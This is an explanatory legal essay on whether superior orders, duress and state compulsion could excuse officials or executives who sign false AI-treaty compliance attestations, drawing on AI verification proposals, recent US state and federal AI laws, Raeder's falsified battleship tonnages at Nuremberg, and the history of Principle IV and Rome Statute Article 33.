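# Superior Orders and State Compulsion as Defences for People Who Falsify Treaty Compliance

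## What is a compliance attestation, and what could its signer plead later?

Superior orders, duress and state compulsion are defences to a criminal charge. A person who raises one usually admits the act but attributes it to somebody more powerful, such as the minister who gave the order, the police officer who made the threat, or the government whose decree left no lawful way to refuse. Courts examined these defences at length after the Second World War, when tribunals at Nuremberg tried German ministers, officers and industrialists, and much of the present law comes from those trials. The trials dealt with killing, forced labour and plunder, and nobody designed the rules with false signatures in mind.

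False compliance attestations could matter a good deal if states ever limit advanced AI by treaty. Suppose a government joins such a treaty, secretly breaks it, and orders an official or a company executive to sign a statement that the country complies. Some years later, the government has fallen, or the executive has changed planes in a country willing to prosecute, and a prosecutor has the signed statement. Could the signer escape conviction by pointing to the order, or to the threat behind it?

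### Declarations by a state, attestations by a person

Weapons treaties mostly rely on declarations by governments. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, declares its stocks and production plants to an international organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors then check them. If a declaration is false, the state has breached the treaty and bears the consequences under it. The diplomat who delivers the declaration does not personally vouch for its contents.

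A compliance attestation is a signed statement by a named official or executive that a treaty is being complied with. American securities law has required similar statements since 2002, when Congress made the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies personally certify their companies' reports. The personal signature matters because a court can imprison a chief executive but not a state.

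What an AI attestation would contain depends on the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three things states might want to verify: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a training run above an agreed size, and whether the model that evaluators tested is the real one. A signer could vouch for any of these, for example by stating, "This site holds 10,000 chips, and none of them took part in a run above the limit."

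### Why a cheating state would want a false one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the parties to a treaty can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Silence is then nearly as damaging to a cheating state as a confession, so the state needs paperwork that looks complete.

A state that wants to hide a forbidden training run needs a detailed false attestation because of the way inspectors would check. Baker and colleagues give verifiers two tasks, which are to confirm that the declared (self-reported) uses of computing power are what the state claims and that no undeclared uses exist. For known data centres, one way to do the second is to add up chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours to account for over a 90-day reporting period.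 If 8 million of them went into a forbidden training run, an honest log would reveal the run, and a log that omitted it would leave 8 million chip-hours unaccounted for. To hide the run, somebody has to record those hours as something harmless, such as customer traffic, and somebody has to sign the records. Usually only the company has the records to do this convincingly.

The signature may also make the attestation more credible. Other governments will discount the word of a government they already suspect, but an executive who risks prison for lying seems more believable. If everyone expects a court to acquit the executive once he or she produces the government's order, the signature adds little to the government's own word. The defences therefore matter to people who design treaties as well as to those who sign attestations under them.

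Getting an insider to sign the false attestation probably has another advantage, because an executive who has signed has a personal reason to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, and they note that the effectiveness of both depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie to an interviewer.

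An early treaty would rely heavily on what people say and sign. Monitoring devices on or near the chips might eventually make this unnecessary by showing what the chips did, but Baker and colleagues expected such devices to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They judged the verification layers that rely on personnel to be the most readily available. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with attempts by well-resourced states to subvert verification. In that setting, the signer's own government is the most likely source of the lie, so a defence based on government pressure would come up in the ordinary case.

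### The law in December 2026

No treaty now in force requires a named person to attest that a country or company complies with limits on AI. The nearest duties appear in a California statute, a New York statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a US federal bill from July 2026. They cover companies' reports to the public and to regulators. None of the three requires an officer of the AI company to sign those reports, and all three impose the penalty for a false report on the company.

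The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, defined as companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large ones may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A large developer that violates these bans faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments added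 the good-faith exemption and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same ban. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The statute defines a developer as a "person", which can include an individual. But an ordinary executive would not be liable as a large developer, because an individual would need to have personally trained a frontier model and earned over $500 million a year.

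New York's registration rules come closer to requiring a personal signature. California has no registration requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that lists its names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, and false information costs it $1,000 a day until it corrects the information. The statute leaves the statement's form to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may ask for a signature. The office opened registration in the autumn of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Unless the office asks for more information than the statute lists, the signer would be vouching for ownership and addresses, not for what the chips did.

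The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. Its text of 22 July would require personal signatures from outsiders rather than from developers. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The largest companies would also need a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner would sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. A developer that knowingly made an inaccurate statement in the report accompanying a new model would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A verifier that knowingly misrepresented something would risk its licence, but the bill sets no fine for the partner who signed.

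Under a harsher clause of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order to halt a dangerous model, or wilfully directs somebody else to do so, could go to prison for up to ten years. The drafters did not threaten individuals with prison for false reports. If passed as it stood in July, the bill would also stop states from enforcing most of what California and New York now require of developers.

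If an executive lied in one of these reports, the company would thus have to pay, and the executive would rarely need a defence under these laws. Whether more general offences would apply to the executive is a separate question. But a few provisions in the three texts affect what a government could lawfully demand, and so what a signer could later plead. All three let a developer redact its published documents to protect national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions. A company whose government wants a fact kept secret can therefore often leave it out, which weakens any later claim that lying was the only way to obey. The California statute also gives way where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees in charge of managing serious risks who report violations, but this doesn't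 protect those employees against threats from a government.

### Four pleas

To plead here means to offer a defence, not to plead guilty. The accused relies on a different fact in each of the four pleas.

Superior orders is the plea that the accused acted on the order of a government or a superior. Suppose a deputy minister receives an attestation from her minister with a note telling her to sign it today. It describes a data centre as idle, but she knows the centre has been running for months. Nobody threatens her, and she signs because her job is to sign what the minister sends her.

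An accused person who pleads duress relies on a threat of serious harm to themselves or another person. Suppose two men from the security service tell a compliance chief that his brother, whom they have arrested, will not live through the week unless he signs the attestation. It hardly matters that the men work for the state, because the plea would be the same if a criminal gang made the threat.

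State compulsion is pressure by a government, through law or threat, that leaves a person or company no lawful way to refuse. Suppose a decree requires every AI company to file an attestation in the ministry's wording and allows the ministry to seize any company that does not. An executive signs a false attestation to save the firm. Nobody is in physical danger, so duress in its usual sense looks doubtful. The executive also has no superior in the government, unlike the deputy minister. Under a related American doctrine, foreign sovereign compulsion, a court may excuse conduct that another state required on its own territory.

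In the authorization defence, the accused pleads that she believed the act was lawful because a superior with apparent authority approved it. For example, an official at the ministry in charge of the treaty might assure an executive that a confidential annex exempts military training runs, and that she can leave one out of her statement. The annex does not exist, but she believes him. Her defence depends on that belief and, in many courts, on how reasonable it was.

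Real cases will mix these pleas. An order from a violent government carries an implied threat, and a defence lawyer will normally raise every plea the facts allow. Judges still have to separate them, because evidence that proves one plea may be worthless for another. For example, a written order shows that the deputy minister had instructions, but not whether she was afraid.

### What a successful plea does to the verdict and the sentence

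To convict a signer of knowingly signing a false attestation, prosecutors have to prove every element of the offence, meaning every fact in its legal definition: the statement was false, the accused signed it, and the accused knew it was false. The signer can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the signer argues | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying an element | I believed the figures were correct. | Not guilty, because the prosecution has not proved knowledge | None |
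| Justification | I knew, but signing was the right thing to do, since it prevented a much greater evil. | Not guilty, and the act counts as lawful | None |
| Excuse | Signing was wrong, but nobody can fairly blame me for giving in to that threat. | Not guilty, although the act remains wrongful | None |
| Mitigation | I did it and I am to blame, but less than other people in my position. | Guilty | Lower |

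Justification and excuse both lead to the signer's acquittal, but the difference matters for other people. If signing was justified, a colleague who forged the chip logs behind the attestation without being threatened may well go free too, because the colleague helped with a lawful act. If signing was only excused, the colleague cannot rely on the excuse, because it covers only the person who was threatened.

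Several pleas can fall under more than one of these headings. Lawyers commonly treat duress as an excuse, but a threat too weak to excuse may still lower the sentence. An order may count as an excuse or only as mitigation, depending on the court and the crime. A plea of authorization does not always deny an element of the offence. The executive who trusted the story about the annex knew that her statement left out a training run, but she was mistaken about the law. If the offence requires only knowledge that the statement was false or incomplete, she needs an excuse, and courts are often reluctant to excuse mistakes about the law. State compulsion has the least settled place of the four. Some courts have treated it as a kind of duress or necessity (the plea that the act avoided a greater or irreparable evil), while foreign sovereign compulsion developed largely in American business litigation,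 where prison was seldom at stake.

Immunity is a separate matter, since it decides whether a court may try the person at all, whatever defence they would have had.

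## Can a person be prosecuted for a false statement about treaty compliance?

A signer needs a defence only if there is a crime to charge, and lying about treaty compliance is not in itself a crime under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the law applied at the Nuremberg trials in its *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). The sixth principle lists three classes of crime: crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, has a similar list. Its Article 5, in *PART 2. Jurisdiction, admissibility and applicable law*, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

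Crimes against peace include waging a war in violation of treaties, but a government that breaks a treaty and lies about it without ever attacking anyone has not committed one, and neither has the person who signed its declarations. Judges at the International Criminal Court also cannot treat a dangerous lie as a crime against humanity by analogy, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime in that way.

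The two best-known rules on orders therefore do not govern a false attestation directly. Principle IV, under which orders do not excuse anyone who had a moral choice, concerns responsibility under international law. Article 33, the Rome Statute's rule on orders, concerns the crimes the court may try. Either rule applies only if a prosecutor connects the attestation to a listed crime. Otherwise, the prosecutor needs a national statute against false statements or a treaty that creates a new offence.

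### The German battleships

The Nuremberg prosecutors had a clear example of a false treaty declaration, but they used it as evidence of something else. The declaration was about the displacement of German battleships, which is the weight of water a ship pushes aside and the usual measure of its size.

The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany's large warships to 10,000 tons. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, and a further agreement of 17 July 1937 capped each battleship at 35,000 tons. The 1937 agreement required each government to report its building programme in the first four months of every year, and to give details of large ships four months before starting work on them. A government could exceed the cap if another power built bigger ships or if its national security required it, but had to tell the other side.

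On 18 February 1938 the German naval high command compared the true size of its battleships with the figures given to Britain. The prosecutors numbered this memo C-23, and a translation appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The last two columns of the table below are derived from the memo's figures.

| Ship | Actual tons | Notified tons | Tons hidden | Excess over the notified figure |
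|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst | 31,300 | 26,000 | 5,300 | 20.4% |
| "F" (the later Bismarck) | 41,700 | 35,000 | 6,700 | 19.1% |
| "H", first version | 56,200 | 46,850 | 9,350 | 20.0% |
| "H", second version | 56,200 | 45,000 | 11,200 | 24.9% |
| "H", third version | 56,200 | 43,000 | 13,200 | 30.7% |

The tribunal's judgment put the falsification at 20 percent. That fits the Scharnhorst and "F" if the excess is measured against the notified figure. The navy hid about 17 percent of the Scharnhorst's true weight and 16 percent of that of "F". The judges may have taken their number from the memo, since the translation that counsel read in court put both classes of ship 20 percent over.

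The notified figure for "F" was exactly the treaty's cap, so the true figure would have revealed a breach. More surprisingly, the navy also understated the Scharnhorst, which at 31,300 tons would have been under the cap for a single ship. An AI company could likewise under-report a training run that was within the limit, and the false attestation would then be the only breach.

The memo also gives a reason for the low figures. One of the navy's offices thought it wrong to notify a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, because other countries might then blame Germany for starting an arms race.

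Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had led the navy since 1928, had to answer for the memo in court. On 16 May 1946 his own lawyer, Walter Siemers, asked whether he disputed the breach of the treaty. Raeder replied, "No, in no way," according to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946). He explained that the navy expected to have very few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible. Its designers, who had not built a heavy warship for years, kept adding internal walls, which made the ships heavier. The navy had reported only the original design figures. Siemers supported this with a sworn statement from Wilhelm Süchting, a former shipbuilding director at the Hamburg yard of Blohm & Voss. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's courtroom transcript, Süchting says that he believed the first designs had matched the notified figures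 and that the navy then asked for changes.

The extra walls may explain why the ships grew, but not why nobody told Britain. David Maxwell Fyfe, the British deputy chief prosecutor, asked Raeder about this on 20 May, and Raeder said he could not give the reason. Maxwell Fyfe then read him the sentence about the arms race and asked whether that was the reason. Raeder said yes, but the records differ on what he added. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he says that the navy was planning for the future and did not want to lose its ships' defensive power, which hardly answers the question. In the printed version, he says that the navy did not want to seem to be increasing its ships' offensive power. This second answer comes close to admitting that the figures were meant to mislead.

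The entries for "H" also fit badly with Raeder's account. The navy could hardly have notified three different sizes for one ship, so the figures look like options. The highest is almost exactly the true tonnage divided by 1.2, which suggests that someone may have calculated it from the true figure.

Siemers had a better argument on the law. In his closing speech, which Project Gutenberg reproduces from the official record, he compared breaking a treaty to breaking a contract between two firms. He said that neither is permissible, but neither is a crime unless the treaty was broken with the aim of waging a war of aggression. He added that other powers were building larger ships, so Germany already had the right to exceed the cap and had merely failed to tell Britain it was doing so. In any case, a protocol of 30 June 1938 raised the cap to 45,000 tons, which was enough for "F" but not for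 a ship of 56,200 tons.

The prosecutors used the false figures to prove a plan for war, so they did not have to show that Siemers was wrong about treaties in general. In January 1946 they had presented Raeder's expansion of the navy as part of the Nazi plan of aggression (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1946). In May, Maxwell Fyfe accused Raeder of twenty years of deliberate deception about Germany's treaty obligations, then said he would use C-23 to move from the breaches to the war plans. He could do so because C-23 consists of extracts from a single navy file. In another extract, a September 1938 opinion on a study of naval war against England, Admiral Carls wrote that Germany could not become a world power without preparing for such a war.

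The judges treated the false figures in much the same way, writing that the breaches mattered because of the motive for the rearmament. They quoted Raeder's 1940 remark that Hitler had hoped to put off the conflict with England until 1944 or 1945. The indictment had four counts, none of which covered false notification. The judges convicted Raeder on three of them and sentenced him to life in prison. According to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*, the findings on aggressive war rest mainly on his presence at Hitler's planning conferences and on the invasion of Norway. The judges traced the idea for that invasion to Raeder himself, and they gave the treaty breaches a few lines.

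Raeder's case offers little guidance on superior orders. Hitler had told him in June 1934 to keep secret the construction of submarines and of warships over 10,000 tons, but Raeder attributed the 1938 figures to design changes, not to an order. Siemers came closer to pleading authorization for the older breaches of the Versailles treaty. He argued that the German cabinet had heard about the navy's secret measures on 18 October 1928 and had expressly accepted responsibility for them, so Raeder was no longer responsible. The judges did not address this argument in their findings on Raeder.

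If the hidden training run had served a war or an attack on civilians, a prosecutor could similarly use a false AI attestation as evidence against the leaders who wanted the run hidden. The signer could also be charged with complicity, which is a crime in its own right under the International Law Commission's Principle VII, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the signer knew what the run was for.

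The crime of aggression would rarely apply, because the Rome Statute reserves it for people who control or direct a state's political or military action. This excludes nearly every company executive and most officials. The statute would probably not cover an unintended disaster either, such as the secretly trained model escaping its developers' control and killing people, because Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge.

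### National laws against false declarations

Ordinary lies are much easier to prosecute under national law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention need information from their chemical companies to make their declarations, and several have made it a crime to supply false information.

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows a minister to demand, by written notice, any information that the minister reasonably believes is necessary for the purposes of the convention. Under section 22(4), a person who knowingly gives a false or misleading answer can be imprisoned for up to two years, fined, or both. The penalty for not answering is lower. If the demand is made through regulations under the Act, a person who fails to comply risks only a fine, and a reasonable excuse is a complete defence. An executive under pressure to lie would therefore be legally safer not answering, and a court would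 probably ask why the executive had not done that.

Other members have similar offences. Australia's 1994 statute makes false or misleading statements and documents a crime. In Singapore, the Law Revision Commission's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (2000) also has a section on false or misleading statements, and another that binds the government.

The United States has a much broader offence, section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. It applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or hides a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The statement need not be under oath, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Chemical companies report to the Commerce Department under the rules that implement the convention, so a lie in such a report falls under section 1001.

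If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, an executive who knowingly lied in an AI company's report to a federal agency could also face prison under section 1001, although the bill itself provides only a civil penalty for the developer. The word "wilfully" in section 1001 could help some signers, because the US Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the false statement was unlawful. The executive who believed the story about the confidential annex might therefore deny an element of the offence, without needing an excuse.

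### When the government wants the lie

These statutes have a serious weakness for treaty purposes, because they do much less to protect a treaty body from a lying state than to protect a state from a lying company.

The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority, an office in the energy department, gathers information from companies, universities and others, and declares it to the international organisation in The Hague. The British offence covers only what the company tells the office. A company chemist who invents a figure can go to prison, but section 22 does not cover an official who changes the chemist's honest figure before sending it on.

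If the government told the company which figure to supply, section 22(4) would still apply on its wording, because the prosecution has to prove a knowingly false statement and need not prove that anybody believed it. But the state that ordered the lie would also have to prosecute it. Scher and Thiergart assume that some states would be willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, and such a state would be very unlikely to prosecute the people who helped it.

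A later government might prosecute the person who signed a false attestation. In the United States, prosecutors normally have five years from the offence to bring a charge under section 1001, so the signer would usually be safe from that charge if the government in office at the time stayed in power longer than that. English law has no general time limit for offences as serious as the one in section 22(4).

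The government that ordered the lie could also prosecute the signer to protect itself. If inspectors find the hidden run, the government can most easily claim that a rogue company deceived everyone, including the ministry, and trying an executive would make this more believable. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem how a verifier could tell whether a government was behind a company's violation. They suggest reporting requirements as a partial answer. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory sooner than foreign inspectors, so its failure to report one would count against it. If the executive were tried, the claim to have followed orders might well be true, and the prosecution would have a strong reason to suppress the evidence.

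Foreign courts are independent of the cheating government, but the signer may not have committed an offence they can try. An executive who signs a false statement for her own ministry has not lied to a country she later travels through, so that country's false-statement law probably doesn't apply. If the treaty required signers to address their attestations to every member government, a US prosecutor would have a reasonable argument, because American courts have applied section 1001 to lies told to US officials abroad. This requirement would be easy for treaty drafters to add, and it would give jurisdiction to the countries that the lie was meant to deceive.

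### Lying to an international court

States have already agreed to punish lies to one international body, the International Criminal Court. Under Article 70 of the Rome Statute, a witness who intentionally gives false testimony after undertaking to tell the truth commits an offence, and so does a party that presents evidence it knows to be false or forged. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Member states must also extend their own laws against perjury and similar offences to cover lies to the court told by their nationals or on their territory. In 2016 the court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates under Article 70 for a scheme to corrupt witnesses in his earlier trial.

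Article 70 would seldom apply to a compliance attestation, because it protects the court's own proceedings. It would not cover a signer's lie to a treaty body in 2030, but if the signer repeated that lie under oath at a former minister's trial before the court in 2036, the testimony would be an offence.

The article is more useful as a model, because the court can prosecute people who lie to it without waiting for their governments to act. A verification body for AI would have inspectors and perhaps a laboratory, but it would probably have to rely on its members' prosecutors and judges.

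### A new offence in an AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty to halt work towards AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The draft leaves many opportunities for false declarations but does not make it an offence to submit one.

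The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments would have to register the type, quantity and location of these chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The treaty's technical body could also require a facility's operators to declare what the chips had been doing, and could rerun some of the declared work to check. Such a declaration is close to the attestation that a cheating government would want an executive to falsify.

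Article IX leaves penalties to each country. Every member would create or empower an agency to punish researchers and organisations for restricted research, which includes work on much better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The penalties would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, and members would pass whatever laws the agency needed. A country could fully comply with Article IX by punishing an engineer who designed a better chip, without punishing the executive who certified that no such work was going on. At most, its courts might convict the executive as an accomplice if the false statement had helped to hide the research.

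In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that penalties may have to be severe, and they point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That precedent is little help with false attestations, because those penalties were for disclosing secrets without permission, whereas a person who makes a false attestation may be keeping a secret that the treaty requires them to reveal.

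Article X of the draft lists "falsification of declarations" among the violations that whistleblowers may report. Members must protect whistleblowers from retaliation, including criminal charges, and offer them and their families asylum. But the consequences of a violation fall on the state. Under Article XI, the draft's governing council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend that members take protective action, which can include military force. An executive who signed the false declaration would face only the penalties that their own country chose to impose. The chemical weapons statutes have the same weakness.

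A footnote to Article IX goes further, suggesting that members might explore widening the concept of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". This would greatly help prosecutors, because the Rome Statute sets no time limit on its crimes and many countries allow their own courts to try crimes against humanity committed abroad. Article 33 of the Statute, which treats orders to commit such crimes more strictly, would also apply.

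It would probably help little against signers, at least for a long time. The footnote is about researchers, so a prosecutor would have to charge the signer with complicity and prove that the researcher acted deliberately and at humanity's expense. Most researchers would say, and many would believe, that they were working for humanity's benefit. Crimes against humanity also require an attack on a civilian population. A training run that has not yet harmed anyone would be hard to classify as such an attack, so the members of the court would have to amend the definition. They adopted their amendments on aggression in 2010, and the court could not use them until 2018.

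A further obstacle is that the draft treaty depends on the United States and China, and neither is a member of the court. Article 4 of the *1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (Centre for International Law, 1998) lets the court exercise its powers on the territory of its members, and on the territory of other states only by special agreement.

A narrower offence looks more practical. The treaty could define a knowingly false attestation as a crime and require every member to adopt that offence in its own law and prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. The conventions on aircraft hijacking and torture already work this way. The executive who changed planes would then risk arrest in any member country, whatever the government at home wanted. The drafters could also specify in the same article whether superior orders are a defence, as some draft weapons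 conventions do by ruling it out. Otherwise, each court would probably apply its own country's rule, and two people who had signed the same document could get different verdicts.

The rule on orders therefore depends on the charge that the prosecutor chooses:

| Route | Charge | Court | Rule on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a listed crime | Complicity in a war crime, a crime against humanity or, rarely, aggression | International Criminal Court, a special tribunal or a national court | Article 33 in the International Criminal Court; Principle IV or national law elsewhere |
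| National false-statement law | Knowingly false statement to the authorities, such as section 22(4) in Britain or section 1001 in the United States | Usually the courts of the country that received the statement | That country's general criminal law |
| Lying to the International Criminal Court | False testimony or evidence under Article 70 | International Criminal Court, or a member's own courts | Probably Article 33, with adjustments, in the International Criminal Court; national law in a member's courts |
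| New treaty offence of false attestation | Knowingly false attestation | Courts of any member that holds the suspect | Whatever the treaty provides; otherwise national law |
| Wider crime against humanity | Complicity in developing superintelligence | International Criminal Court, if its members amend the statute, or a national court | Article 33 in the International Criminal Court; national law elsewhere |

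## Does an order from one's own government excuse?

International courts since 1945 have generally refused to acquit people just because a government ordered the crime, although an order may lower the sentence. The Rome Statute relaxed this slightly in 1998, in practice only for war crimes. These rules do not directly cover false attestation. But drafters who need a rule on orders tend to borrow an existing one, as those who set up the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals did, so a new offence of false attestation would probably include some version of these rules.

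### The superior alone, and the exception made at Leipzig

Early in the twentieth century the usual answer was that an order did excuse. Lassa Oppenheim wrote in his 1906 treatise on international law that an enemy could not punish soldiers for breaking the laws of war on orders, because "the commanders are alone responsible". Charles Garraway, a British army lawyer who helped negotiate the Rome Statute, tells this history in *Superior Orders and the International Criminal Court* (2024), on Articles of War, a law blog at the US military academy at West Point. He explains that people then saw soldiers as tools, so punishing one for obeying an order would have seemed as silly as punishing a gun. Under Oppenheim's rule, the deputy minister who signs whatever her minister sends her would escape punishment for the lie, and her minister alone would be responsible.

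Germany's highest court narrowed the rule at Leipzig in 1921, when it tried Germans whom the Allies had accused of war crimes. Two of the cases concerned hospital ships. Karl Neumann had torpedoed the Dover Castle on the orders of the German Admiralty, which claimed that Britain was using such ships for military purposes. The court acquitted him because he had believed the order to be a lawful reprisal. In the other case, the submarine commander Helmut Patzig had sunk the Llandovery Castle and then had the survivors shot in their lifeboats. Two of his lieutenants stood trial without him and argued that they had acted on his order. The court convicted them and sentenced each to four years in prison.

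The Leipzig judges accepted that a subordinate need not question an order and can normally assume it is legal. He loses this protection if everybody, himself included, knows beyond doubt that the order is illegal. The judges pointed out that the submarine's crew had stopped the boats, questioned the people in them and learned the facts. Neumann had only the Admiralty's word for what the British were doing, and he could hardly check it from a submarine. A signer who has read the chip logs is closer to the lieutenants than to Neumann, at least in knowing the facts.

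### Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter

The Allies began planning their own trials with something close to the Leipzig rule and ended with a much stricter one. According to Garraway, a sub-committee of a body they set up in 1941 would have allowed the plea unless the order was "blatantly illegal". By 1945 the Allied commission on war crimes had given up finding a rule everyone could accept. The United States then suggested letting the judges decide whether an order was a defence or only mitigation. Major General Iona Nikitchenko, the Soviet negotiator, asked whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out a superior's orders. The result was Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, under which an order does not free the defendant from responsibility but may lower the sentence if justice requires it.

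Nikitchenko's remark makes sense for a defendant such as Raeder, who ran the German navy. It makes less sense for a junior officer, but the Allies put a similar clause into Control Council Law No. 10, the law for trying lesser suspects in Germany. Defence lawyers responded by reframing the same facts, and some American judges were receptive. In the Hostage Case, the judges asked whether the order was manifestly illegal and whether the accused knew it was unlawful. In the Einsatzgruppen Case, against leaders of the mobile killing squads, the judges treated superior orders as a form of duress.

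The main Nuremberg tribunal had already left room for the plea in its 1946 judgment. Its judges applied Article 8 but added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", not whether an order existed. They did not explain what would make moral choice impossible, and elsewhere in the judgment they treated Article 8 as ruling out the plea altogether. American judges later applied the moral-choice test to company directors.

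### What "moral choice" added in 1950

The International Law Commission had to turn this into a general principle in June 1950. Jean Spiropoulos, the Greek lawyer who drafted Principle IV, based it on Article 8 and mentioned moral choice only in his commentary. The Commission's *Summary record of the 46th meeting* (1950) shows that Jesús María Yepes of Colombia objected at once. He conceded that a high official in a government's inner councils might be free to refuse an order, but argued that a soldier who may lose his life by refusing is not free, and that the law should not hold people responsible for acts they could not avoid.

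Georges Scelle, the French chairman, was thinking of a case then before the French courts. German soldiers had shut old men, women and children in the church at Oradour and set fire to it, and some lawyers thought the soldiers should be acquitted because they had to obey or be killed. Scelle did not say how the case should end, but he wanted Principle IV to mention acquittal as well as mitigation. Roberto Córdova of Mexico, by contrast, compared an officer who orders torture to a gang leader who forces one of his men to commit a crime, and said a man must act rightly even if he is killed for it.

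James Brierly, the British member, proposed keeping Spiropoulos's text but adding the tribunal's own phrase as a proviso, so that an order would not free a person from responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The next day, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 47th meeting* (1950), he explained that a person without moral freedom could not be guilty, and that a person who had any option could not use the order as a defence.

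Other members supported the amendment for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Ricardo Alfaro of Panama thought orders should never free anyone from responsibility. He said that every act in a dictatorship goes back to an order from the top, so everyone except Hitler could have used the excuse. He also thought refusal was possible even under Hitler, since Field Marshal Rommel had burned the 1942 order to kill captured commandos. Yepes replied that Hitler's orders proved his own point, because subordinates could disregard them only in theory. Faris el-Khoury of Syria wanted to judge people by their freedom to choose, regardless of orders. He observed that hundreds of thousands of people had committed atrocities under orders and never been tried, which he took as an implied admission that they were not guilty.

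The opponents mostly complained that Brierly was changing the law while claiming to restate it. Córdova said that the new wording allowed orders to be a complete defence, which neither the Charter nor the judgment did. J. P. A. François of the Netherlands accused Brierly of camouflaging the decision in a formula that decided nothing. Shuhsi Hsu of China thought that the proviso would weaken the rule. Spiropoulos had once read the judgment as Brierly did, but had since found two passages in it that flatly excluded the plea. He opposed Brierly's wording even though he wanted the Commission to abandon the strict rule in the criminal code it was drafting, because he did not think that the Nuremberg judges had abandoned it.

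The amendment passed by nine votes to three, and Principle IV as a whole passed by eight to two, with two abstentions. The version adopted that day still contained a sentence on mitigation. The Commission removed that sentence from the final text, leaving punishment to the courts, but kept Brierly's proviso.

François had a point about the formula. Yepes withdrew his amendment, which would have let judges acquit whenever justice required it, because members told him that Brierly's amounted to the same thing. As Brierly explained it, the proviso is much narrower. It acquits a soldier who would have been shot for refusing, since he had no choice, but the order itself does not excuse him. A deputy minister who could have refused and lost her post did have a choice, so Principle IV would not help her. Alfaro's argument about dictatorships also applies to a state that cheats on an AI treaty. The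 minister, the deputy minister and the executive could probably each produce an instruction from somebody higher up, and if instructions excused them, prosecutors would have almost nobody left to charge.

### The three conditions of Article 33

Article 33 of the Rome Statute starts from the same position as Principle IV, that an order from a government or a superior does not relieve anyone of responsibility. The exception is different. An accused person can escape conviction by meeting three conditions together:

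- they were under a legal obligation to obey orders of the government or superior in question;
- they did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

None of the listed conditions concerns threats, which the statute covers separately under duress. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that coerce one, which helps explain how Principle IV differs from Article 33. Principle IV mostly helps people whom an order coerced, while Article 33 is for people who trusted an order they should not have trusted. Vallini bases Article 33 on instinctive obedience, which fairly describes a deputy minister who signs out of habit, though she would still have to meet all three conditions.

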